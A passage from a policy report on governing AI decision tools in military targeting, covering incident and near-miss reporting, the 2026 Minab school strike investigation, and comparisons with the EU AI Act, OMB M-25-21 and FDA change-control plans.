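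Giving the officer more power could, however, weaken the commander's sense of responsibility. Staff might take the officer's silence as proof that a tool was safe. IAPS warns that the software already frames the commander's decision. An apparent expert endorsement could make the commander even less likely to question the software. The officer should therefore be able to stop a tool but never to approve one. The commander would still sign each approval and would have to decide personally whether to resume use after a pause.

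In Britain, the senior officers' statements all reported a shortage of suitably qualified people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. Technical experts who helped the senior officers alongside their main jobs did well on some projects, but the ministry thinks larger organisations need dedicated teams. Under JSP 936, a project's ethics manager may also hold another post, such as safety manager, if competent and sufficiently independent.

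A part-time officer would probably suit a supply depot that uses AI to forecast demand for spare parts. A targeting unit needs an officer with more time, because a weekly audit of 100 cases takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes a case. An officer with one free afternoon a week could not do that audit or supervise it properly.

The US military would struggle to find enough specialists to serve as responsible AI officers. One officer for every 500 of Maven's 100,000 users would mean 200 officers. The Pentagon has not finished defining its AI workforce, and as of September 2025 it had given GAO no update on its plans to do so.

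But most unit officers would not have to be data scientists. In the tanker case, the officer only had to count rejections and realise that some accepted flags were probably wrong too. Comparing the two kinds of compression required a specialist, who could serve many units. If 200 officers each asked for one such analysis a month, and each analysis took a day, the work would occupy about ten specialists full-time, which is as many people as the Responsible AI Division was authorised to have.

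## Recording and investigating incidents

In the hypothetical tanker case, the responsible AI officer warned other units about the faulty update. That warning will be forgotten within a few postings unless someone keeps it where later units can find it. CSET wants armed forces to keep records of AI incidents as they already do for mishaps, partly because transparency would build trust.

### What a unit should report

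An incident is an event in which an AI tool or its use contributed to harm. A near miss is an event in which the tool or its use could have contributed to harm but did not. These definitions are better suited to classifying an event after an investigation than to deciding whether to report it, because the investigation has to establish whether the tool contributed. If units reported only the events they already blamed on AI, a commander who believed that a strike had gone wrong through human error would not report it, and nobody would check the software.

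A better trigger is that something went seriously wrong, or nearly did, and a decision tool was in use at any stage. Investigators can later classify the tool's role as causal, irrelevant or unresolved. The trigger should cover missed threats and attacks on friendly troops as well as strikes on civilians. User errors count too, such as using a detector outside its approved district or asking a language model to estimate casualties when nobody has tested it for that task.

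A workable rule is to report as a near miss any wrong output that got past at least one human check before someone caught it. Counting every rejected flag would give units too many reports to read, and their routine logs already hold those cases. In the tanker case, this rule covers the four flags that analysts had accepted. The jump from one rejected tanker to 11 also deserves a report, as a fault in the tool.

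Near misses are valuable partly because they are more common than mistaken strikes. Suppose a detector raises ten wrong flags a day, analysts accept 27% of them, as the sonar operators did, and a second check stops nine in ten of those. Over 30 days, the unit would have about 73 near misses and eight mistaken strikes. If assessors could confirm only one mistaken strike in five, they would know of one or two. They would know of all the near misses, because someone caught each one.

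#### The definition in NSPM-11

The White House defines "AI incident response" more narrowly in NSPM-11. The term means preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks by adversaries. (Spillage is the escape of classified data onto a system not cleared to hold it.)

This is close to a definition from computer security. It would cover a hacker corrupting a detector, and probably a detector that stops working well in snow, but probably not an analyst approving a decoy as a target or a platform that works perfectly and displays a record ten years out of date. These last two are among the most likely ways for a decision tool to contribute to a wrongful death.

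The unclassified memorandum also defines the term but doesn't use it anywhere else, so the definition creates no duty to report anything. The classified annex may use it. The memorandum required a governance policy by 3 September that included "reporting requirements". It is unclear whether officials issued the policy on time, or whether it requires reports of incidents or only of how agencies use AI.

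### What a useful record contains

The table fills in a record for the tanker that reached the list of proposed strikes. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and model version | Launcher detector 4.2, on a platform that the contractor updated on the evening of 3 March |
| Context | Northern district, dry and clear, 4 March, within the commander's approval |
| Input | Drone clip, its compression setting, and the source and date of every other record used |
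| Output | "Launcher", 91% confidence, with a copy of the screen |
| Human action | Analyst accepted the flag after six minutes; the cell added it to the proposed strikes |
| Outcome | Near miss. The commander removed the target before a strike |
| Contributing causes | New compression blurred the tank's outline; the confirming radar track showed a vehicle but not its type; the analyst did not replay the clip |
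| Correction | Detector limited to warnings; contractor to restore the old compression; other units warned; retest due before full use |

Because the detector's version number had not changed, the record has to include the platform and its settings as well.

An incident record needs the output as it appeared on the screen, including any warning and whether someone dismissed it. Recording this matters even more for a language model, which may answer the same question differently the next day. A note that the analyst "consulted the model" is nearly useless to investigators, who need the analyst's question, the documents the model retrieved and the full reply.

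The form should have room for several causes. "Human error" is rarely enough, because the next unit cannot learn from it what to change. In this case, a reader can act on each of the three causes separately, by testing the compression, requiring a second source that can identify the vehicle type, or making analysts replay the clip.

A unit can complete every field of the incident record down to the outcome within a day, but finding the causes may take weeks. Recording the causes separately lets a warning go out before anyone has decided who was at fault.

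### How the military handles mishaps

The American services already report accidents such as crashes, fires and collisions, and grade them by severity. Under thresholds the Pentagon set in 2019, a Class A mishap kills or totally and permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs at least $2.5 million. Class B covers permanent partial disability, three or more people hospitalized, or at least $600,000 in damage. Class C covers at least $60,000 in damage or an injury that keeps someone off work, and Class D covers smaller losses. The services investigate the more serious classes more thoroughly.

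This scale suits aircraft better than software. The tanker near miss caused no harm, so it would rank at the bottom. But the same update had reached other units, and any of them might have struck a tanker with its driver inside. An AI incident should therefore get a second grade for the worst harm it could plausibly have caused.

After a serious crash, the services usually run two investigations. The safety investigation aims only to prevent future accidents. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those witnesses' statements to punish anyone. A separate legal or accident investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, compensation claims and the public.

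Safety investigations need to be separate from disciplinary ones because people who fear punishment leave things out. An analyst might admit to a safety investigator that nobody on the night shift replays the clips any more. If their career were at stake, the same analyst would probably say only that the shift followed procedure, and the unit would never learn that its second check had stopped working. But a confidential inquiry can't be the only one, because bereaved families may never hear what the analyst admitted.

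### Where an AI-assisted strike falls

If a missile hits the building its crew aimed at, and the building turns out to be a school, no equipment has failed. Several existing processes could examine the strike, but each was set up for a different purpose.

| Process | Main question | Weakness where a decision tool was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap investigation | What caused the accident, and how can the service prevent another? | Suits crashes better than deliberate attacks on the wrong target |
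| Battle damage assessment | Did the strike hit and damage its target? | If the target list was wrong, a precise hit can look like a success |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Is it more likely than not that a US operation harmed civilians? | Can confirm the harm without explaining how the target got on the list |
| Legal investigation | Did anyone break the law or neglect a duty? | Gives witnesses a reason to say little |

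The legal process is compulsory in serious cases. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, says that a credible allegation triggers the duty to investigate, and that an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires forces to report possible violations. It adds that US military law punishes dereliction of duty without proof of intent. Prosecutors would need to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. An analyst who skipped a required check could face a court martial even if they did not know that the building was a school.

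This makes a parallel safety investigation more necessary. The Pentagon's rules for friendly fire are a reasonable model. Under them, the theatre commander must open a legal investigation, and a military service may add a safety investigation. The same rules could apply to strikes on the wrong target whenever a decision tool was in use. The safety team's first job would be to secure the tool's logs.

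The US military has been losing capacity to assess civilian harm. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had scaled back its civilian-protection office. An inspector general's report found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian protection, one of which requires it to run a centre for that work.

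The nearest thing to a dedicated AI process is in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. According to Tradewind's page, project teams should add near misses to an "RAI Incident Repository" and lessons learned to a separate repository of AI uses, so that other projects can benefit. The instruction was still online in September 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone maintains the incident repository now or how many entries it holds. The instruction is also meant for the teams that develop and manage a tool, and they may never hear about a mistake in a targeting cell unless the cell has its own duty to report.

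### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties from open sources, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

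#### Official statements and findings

American officials have said little on the record. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee on 19 May that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and found that only the one in Minab "correlated" with a US strike. Cooper described the site as "an active IRGC base". Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported from the same hearing, in *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*, that the investigation was nearly finished.

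In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). President Trump had first blamed Iran. By July, he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted there could ever be "a conclusive report". As of 21 September, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

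On 18 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the attack was a war crime because those responsible had acted recklessly. *When Intelligence Fails* had argued in March that the facts then known fell well short of a war crime, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The two differ partly over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, but reports of ignored warnings had also appeared between March and September.

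#### What anonymous sources told reporters

Most public information about the causes of the strike on a school in Iran comes from anonymous officials. In March, The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that the military's preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. Two people confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error.

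The reported error was an outdated classification. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had classified the building as part of the naval base, which it once was, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification to draw up coordinates without checking it against current imagery. Satellite images support this part of the account. Just Security describes how, between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

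In July, three sources told CNN that the people approving targets had been warned repeatedly to verify old intelligence again, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

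The sources disagree about AI's role in the error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common kind of human mistake in war. In September, officials described to Bloomberg News a "cascade of preventable failures". They listed gaps in information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, a compressed schedule for compiling targets, and overreliance on AI.

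#### What remains inference

Central Command used the Maven Smart System heavily in the campaign, but no public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or labelled it as military. *When Intelligence Fails* hypothesizes that if Maven or a similar tool took in the DIA's old classifications without a verification step, the software may have made an error already in the DIA's data look like a confident analytical judgement.

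An outdated record was probably the direct cause, since the imagery and several news organisations' sources point to it. Such an error can happen without AI. *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The claim about bypassed warnings has less support because it comes from a few people speaking to one outlet, CNN. If it is true, the lesson changes considerably, because users overrode correct warnings from a database, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias.

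AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work and leaving less time to check the date of each record. This explanation would fit the accounts of both the officials who blamed human error and those who blamed overreliance on AI. It is speculation until someone publishes how the target list was compiled.

The human checks failed in all of these accounts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is persuasive for a fixed building that had been a school for about ten years. The legal review may not have been an independent safeguard, because lawyers who relied on the same DIA classification would have repeated its mistake.

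### Which records would settle the question

Investigators could establish whether a decision tool contributed by comparing a few records, if Central Command kept them.

| Record | Evidence that a tool contributed | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| History of the site's entry in the target database | Software copied the old classification into a newer record and made it look current | A person entered it years ago and no software altered it |
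| Log of how the school joined the February list | A tool proposed the site or moved it up the ranking | An officer took it from an existing plan |
| Image of the approver's screen | The platform left out the warning about old data or made it hard to find | The platform showed the warning and someone dismissed it |
| Model outputs about the site | A detector labelled the building as military, or a language model summarised old reports as current | No model assessed the site, or one identified it as a school |
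| Review log | Reviewers approved it in seconds, citing the tool's ranking | Reviewers opened recent imagery and misread it |

No single row would be decisive. Even if an officer took the school from an old plan, for example, a ranking tool might have moved it from the second week's targets to the first morning's before anyone had checked it.

Investigators could then replay the case by loading the software version and data from February, restoring any missing warning, and checking whether the school still reached the top of the list. They could also show the same screens, mixed with ordinary targets, to other qualified officers. If most of them approved the school, the display or the workload would be a more likely cause than one officer's carelessness.

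A replay is possible only if someone preserved the software. If the platform's language models changed every month, the February version would have been five versions out of date by July, and the company hosting it might have retired it. A report of serious harm should therefore automatically freeze the logs, the data and a working copy of every model involved.

The missiles' launch and impact times would settle another dispute, over how long passed between the first two strikes. *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils to a prayer room and telephone parents. According to Airwars, a teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. If the gap was under a minute, staff had almost no chance to see the first result and stop the next missile. If it was ten minutes, investigators need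 to know who was watching the surveillance feed.

### Lessons held back during the war

Cohen reports that Central Command had results from the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

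Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance, but a US official told CNN that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the case needed investigators from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. The official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

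The need for independence is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own data, but it doesn't explain why the lessons had to wait. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also "locked down" the interviews with service members, although what they said could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Every targeting cell could have received a safety warning in the first week to check the date on each fixed target and stop bypassing the database's warnings. Issuing it would not have required naming anyone or waiting for a finding of fault.

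### Publication and secrecy

A central repository would help most with faults that are too rare for one unit to notice. If a fault causes one near miss a year in each of 50 units, each unit sees what looks like an isolated mistake, while the repository receives about one report a week. Developers could also use the reports to choose test cases, and units could read about a tool's earlier failures before adopting it.

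The argument for publishing part of the incident repository is that institutions have reasons to hide embarrassing records. Cohen's sources connect the missing third stage to an earlier dispute, in which a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Defense Secretary Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. If the sources are right, a repository that only the chain of command could read would be least reliable for the most serious incidents.

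There are also good reasons to keep incident records secret. An enemy who read that a detector mistakes tankers for launchers when video is heavily compressed would know how to create false alarms. An entry about missed launchers would be even more useful, because the enemy could learn from it how to hide them. A collection of such entries could reveal which tools a force uses and where. Fear of publicity can also discourage people from reporting incidents, just as fear of punishment does.

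These arguments are strong reasons to withhold technical details but weak reasons to withhold facts that outsiders can already see. Journalists and researchers had identified the school, the damage and the probable type of missile within two weeks of the strike. Publishing the reason the building was on the list would give Iran little military advantage, unless the explanation named particular sources or sensors.

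In its entry on Minab, Airwars lists victims by name, links parents to children and explains why it excludes deaths it can't corroborate. It raised its minimum count from 152 to 157 as evidence arrived, while an Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. An outside record can therefore establish a lot about who died, but research in Minab could not reveal what an officer at Central Command saw on a screen.

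One compromise is to keep a classified version and a public version of each entry. The classified version would hold the full record, which units, testers and developers with the right clearance could read. The public version of the tanker case might read: "After a software update, a vehicle detector mislabelled civilian trucks. Staff caught the error before any strike, and the contractor reversed the update." This omits the compression method, the district and the detector's name, but still lets Congress count incidents and ask whether the faults were fixed.

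Accident investigations already divide information in a similar way. The Air Force normally releases a report on the facts of a serious crash but withholds confidential statements made to safety investigators.

For more sensitive incidents, delaying publication may work better than heavy redaction, because disclosing a weakness does less harm once developers have removed it. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a service could keep an investigation open to avoid publishing unwelcome findings. A rule could require the service to publish a summary within 90 days unless an official outside the command involved grants an extension. For Minab, the first deadline would have been 29 May.

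Members of Congress have pressed for disclosure since the Minab school airstrike. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded "an unclassified accounting" of it. The White House had earlier said that it would release a full report, and the Senate committee's defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until it does, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). That limit may embarrass Hegseth, but a standing deadline for releasing reports would also cover strikes that get little public attention.

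### Incidents between states

CSET's case for building trust through transparency also applies to rivals. Suppose a decision tool mislabels a fishing boat as a missile launcher in disputed waters, and a commander sinks it. The other government believes the attack was deliberate and has to decide within hours whether to retaliate. If the commander's government promptly tells it that the strike was a mistake and provides convincing evidence, that could prevent a wider fight.

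The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard it is to convince another government that a strike was a mistake. The United States apologised, blamed faulty maps and databases, and sent an envoy to Beijing to explain the error. Chinese officials said the explanation was not convincing. Blaming an AI tool could sound just as much like an excuse, particularly from a government that had never admitted to such an error before. The explanation would be more credible if the government had already published records of other incidents, including minor ones that nobody had forced it to disclose.

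In September 2026, after a summit between the two countries, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The governments could use such a channel to report a mistake well before an investigation can explain it. It is unclear which events they must report, whether the channel covers military decision tools, and who would answer a message at night.

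If American officials applied the definition in NSPM-11, they would notify China about a hacked or malfunctioning system. But they might not notify China about a strike in which the software had correctly displayed an old record, even though China would have just as much reason to mistake that strike for an act of war.

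## Comparison with civilian high-risk AI rules

Civilian rules already include many of the duties that CSET proposes for armed forces. A company that sells hiring software in the European Union will have to test it, build in logging and report serious harm. An American agency that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit must train the staff who act on its output. Both sets of rules exclude most military decision tools, but they show which duties officials thought ordinary organisations could meet.

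### The European exclusion and mixed uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to its use. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes such as policing, hiring and border control (Annex III).

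Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, quoted by the legal site Verfassungsblog, excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two reasons for it. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of member states. Military activities are also subject to public international law, which lawmakers considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI involved in the use of lethal force.

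International law regulates less of the use of these tools than the recital suggests. It governs whom forces may attack and what care they must take, but it sets no error rate, operator exam or logging period for the software that proposes targets. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers a tool that only makes recommendations.

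The word "exclusively" matters when a tool has civilian uses too. The table applies the recital to four cases.

| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a launcher detector only to armies | No |
| An army lends the detector to the police for a weekend | Yes, to the police's use, and the police must make sure the detector complies |
| The company sells the same product to armies and police forces | Yes, to the product, but not to the armies' use of it |
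| An army buys a civilian language model and uses it to draft target lists | Not to that use. The developer keeps its duties for civilian customers |

Even when the Act applies, it may impose few requirements. A detector that helps police find stolen lorries is probably not high-risk. Software that scores people for links to armed groups would probably be high-risk if police used it to predict crime, and the Act bans some tools of that kind.

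The boundary is harder to draw in security work. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. An agency could use the same tool to look for both terrorists and drug smugglers. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*, human rights groups fear that police will use the exemption to get around the Act's bans, although the European Commission's guidelines place Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, within the Act's scope.

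The European Union's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there is no evidence on how well they work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the start for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national governments' slow work on their assessment systems.

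### The American guidance and its missing counterpart

OMB, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these tools, and must safely stop using any that don't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

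M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, according to the scope section of AGORA's archived copy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). US law defines such systems to include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons, but not routine payroll or personnel software. The memorandum presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including the use of "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" that could seriously injure people, which sounds like a description of Maven. Because of the exclusion, the Pentagon does not have to follow the minimum practices for an algorithm that helps choose what to bomb, although it must follow them for one that helps choose which civilian employees to promote.

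Public reporting has the same gap. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies from the yearly inventories of AI uses, and M-25-21 exempts the Pentagon from listing any individual uses.

The guidance that M-25-21 replaced also excluded national security systems. OMB (2024) said it "strongly believes" that AI in these systems needs proper management, but it left them out because an executive order had reserved them for a separate national security memorandum. The White House rescinded that memorandum, NSM-25, through NSPM-11 in June 2026.

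NSPM-11 ordered a replacement governance policy, due by 3 September from OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these networks. The policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". It is unclear whether they issued it. If they did not, the United States has had no government-wide minimum practices for AI in national security systems since June, other than any in the classified annex.

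Cybersecurity offers a precedent for a common minimum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out how the same committee works. GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* reports that under the order, national security systems must at least meet the baselines set by NIST, the civilian standards agency, unless the committee sets complementary standards. A similar AI policy would start from M-25-21 and require a reason for each departure.

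Adopting M-25-21 in full would still leave a loophole. Under a footnote, AI used in a high-impact process is not necessarily high-impact itself if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An office could argue that Maven's ranking is only background information because an officer approves each target. Article 6(3) of the AI Act makes a similar exception for some systems that do not materially influence a decision. But automation bias makes that influence hard to judge from a description of the procedure. In the simulated drone mission described earlier, people reversed most of the identifications that a robot contradicted, although the robot's responses were random.

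### Measure by measure

The table compares the two civilian frameworks with the position of military decision tools.

| Measure | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | Military decision tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Conformity assessment before sale or use, usually by the provider itself (Article 43) | Testing, an impact assessment and a signature accepting the risk | In Britain, more senior approval for higher risks. In the US, separate testing and security rules, many open to waiver |
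| Human oversight | People must be able to disregard, override or stop the system (Article 14) | Oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Mostly left to the commander |
| Operator competence | Overseers need competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Periodic training and assessment on the specific system | No general exam |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Traceability where possible | No public minimum period |
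| Reassessment after change | New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | Reassessment after a significant modification, including a new context | US programmes set their own triggers, and the Pentagon's test manual excludes generative AI |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, 10 days or two days (Article 73) | No separate duty | Mishap rules that fit accidents better than wrong targets |
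| Outside supervision | National authorities and the EU's AI Office (Articles 74 and 75) | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB receives waivers | Auditors and legislators, but no regulator |
| Remedies | Complaint and explanation (Articles 85 and 86) | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Investigations and discretionary payments |

#### Approval and waivers

Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems approve their own products by checking them against the requirements and signing a declaration. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems. As written, Britain's JSP 936 is stricter because it sends critical risks to the top of the defence ministry.

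M-25-21 requires a review by someone who did not help develop the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, so that official receives any objections before signing. A military project could adopt this requirement now with few extra resources.

The memorandum also has good rules for waivers. A chief AI officer may waive a practice only after explaining in writing why following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary where the law allows. If these rules applied to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, a decision to waive a test in a hurry would be reviewed within a year.

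Article 46 of the AI Act lets police or civil protection authorities facing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life use a high-risk system before anyone has authorised it, if they apply for permission during or straight after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. Armed forces could adopt the provision for use before authorisation when they urgently need a tool, but stopping its use and discarding the results would do little good after a strike.

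#### Oversight and competence

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border work.

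If the sonar experiment had required a second operator to agree before a cue was accepted, and the two operators' mistakes were independent, the share of false cues accepted would have fallen from 27% to about 7%, but the share of valid cues lost would have risen from 22% to 39%. The drop in false cues would be smaller if both operators looked at the same blurred video.

The European rules on competence have become weaker. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations must only "take measures to support" it, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. M-25-21 comes closest to CSET's proposal because it calls for training and assessment on the particular system and how the agency uses it, but it does not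 require an operator who does badly to stop using the tool.

#### Logs and changes

A six-month minimum for logs would be too short for a serious military incident. The strike in Minab was on 28 February, and the Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 21 September, more than six months later. Under the Act, providers and deployers must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A military rule could require ordinary logs to be kept for a year, in addition to the freeze after serious harm.

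The two frameworks differ on what counts as a change. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Snowfall where a launcher detector is operating would not qualify. In M-25-21, a significant modification includes a change in the context of use that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. This is almost exactly a context shift, so the American definition would suit a commander better.

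#### Incident reports

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance uses this definition and offers a reporting template, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The word "indirectly" is important for decision tools because it can cover a doctor who harms a patient after trusting a tool's wrong reading of a scan and, by analogy, an officer who trusts a wrong label.

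Providers must report most serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries. A first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 73, which contains these reporting duties, but it can have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

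If a ten-day rule had covered the Minab strike, and anyone had suspected that an AI tool contributed, the first report would have been due around 10 March. Central Command had its early damage assessments by then.

Article 73 suits armed forces badly in two ways. It covers only harm that has happened, so an error caught just before a strike would not count. It also puts the main duty to report on the provider, which learns of many incidents from its customers. A contractor may have no access to a classified operation, so the unit using the tool would have to report first.

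#### Supervision and remedies

The European Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order companies to keep data, and demand access to a system and explanations of it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. M-25-21 creates nothing comparable, since its independent reviewer works for the agency whose system is under review.

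Vendors' terms of use have been another outside check on military AI, but NSPM-11 weakens that check. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower. It refers to a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, and agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Weakening this check makes public rules more necessary, even though there are good democratic reasons not to let a company decide how an army fights.

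Civilian law helps least with remedies. Someone refused a loan can ask for an explanation and a human review, but an army can't consult people before attacking them, and those it kills can't appeal. The closest equivalent before an attack is a way for civilians to correct the army's records. Aid organisations already send armies the coordinates of hospitals, and a school could do the same. These corrections have to reach the people who choose targets. Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz before they bombed it in 2015. Enemies could also register false sites to shield launchers, so someone would have to check the submissions.

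After an attack, families could at least receive an explanation. The US military can make payments without admitting fault, but it has no duty to do so, and parents can receive a payment without learning why a school was on a target list.

### Two civilian methods for systems that change

#### Pre-agreed change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If its AI improves with new data, the manufacturer would have to either apply repeatedly or stop updating the model. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

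The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and states how it will reduce the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if each version passes the agreed tests. Other significant changes go through the usual process. Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that the provider set out in its first assessment do not require another one.

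A plan for the launcher detector might permit retraining on images from a new district. Independent testers would keep 200 labelled launcher clips hidden from the developer, and a new version would have to detect the launcher in at least 172 of them. A version that still found 90% of launchers would pass about 97% of the time, while one that had dropped to 80% would pass about 2% of the time. The testers would need a similar limit for false alarms. Because the clips are already labelled, the test could take an afternoon.

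The most useful practice armed forces could adopt from medicine is probably to agree on the acceptance standard once, before they are under the pressure of a 30-day deadline. Later versions then only have to meet that standard.

Such a plan works best for narrow tools. A vendor's update to a frontier language model may be an entirely new model with different abilities, and no one can list those changes in advance. A plan for such a model could still fix the tests for a few approved tasks, such as summarising reports, and keep all other functions switched off until someone has examined them. The stored clips would also need to be replaced regularly, because the enemy's decoys will change.

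#### Staged supervision

Another method is to loosen supervision as a tool's record grows. Suppose a health regulator lets software write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a few topical treatments. A physician has to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

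If the software made no errors in 100 cases, the 3/*n* rule would put its error rate below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. That would be reasonable for acne treatment, where a patient notices a rash and stops using the cream. In the Iran campaign, an error rate of 0.6% across 13,000 targets would have meant 78 wrong targets.

The pace of use is another problem. At the reported rate for the first day of that campaign, a targeting tool would pass its 100th case in under two and a half hours and its 500th in twelve hours. Supervision would loosen twice before most of the damage assessments had arrived to show how the tool had performed.

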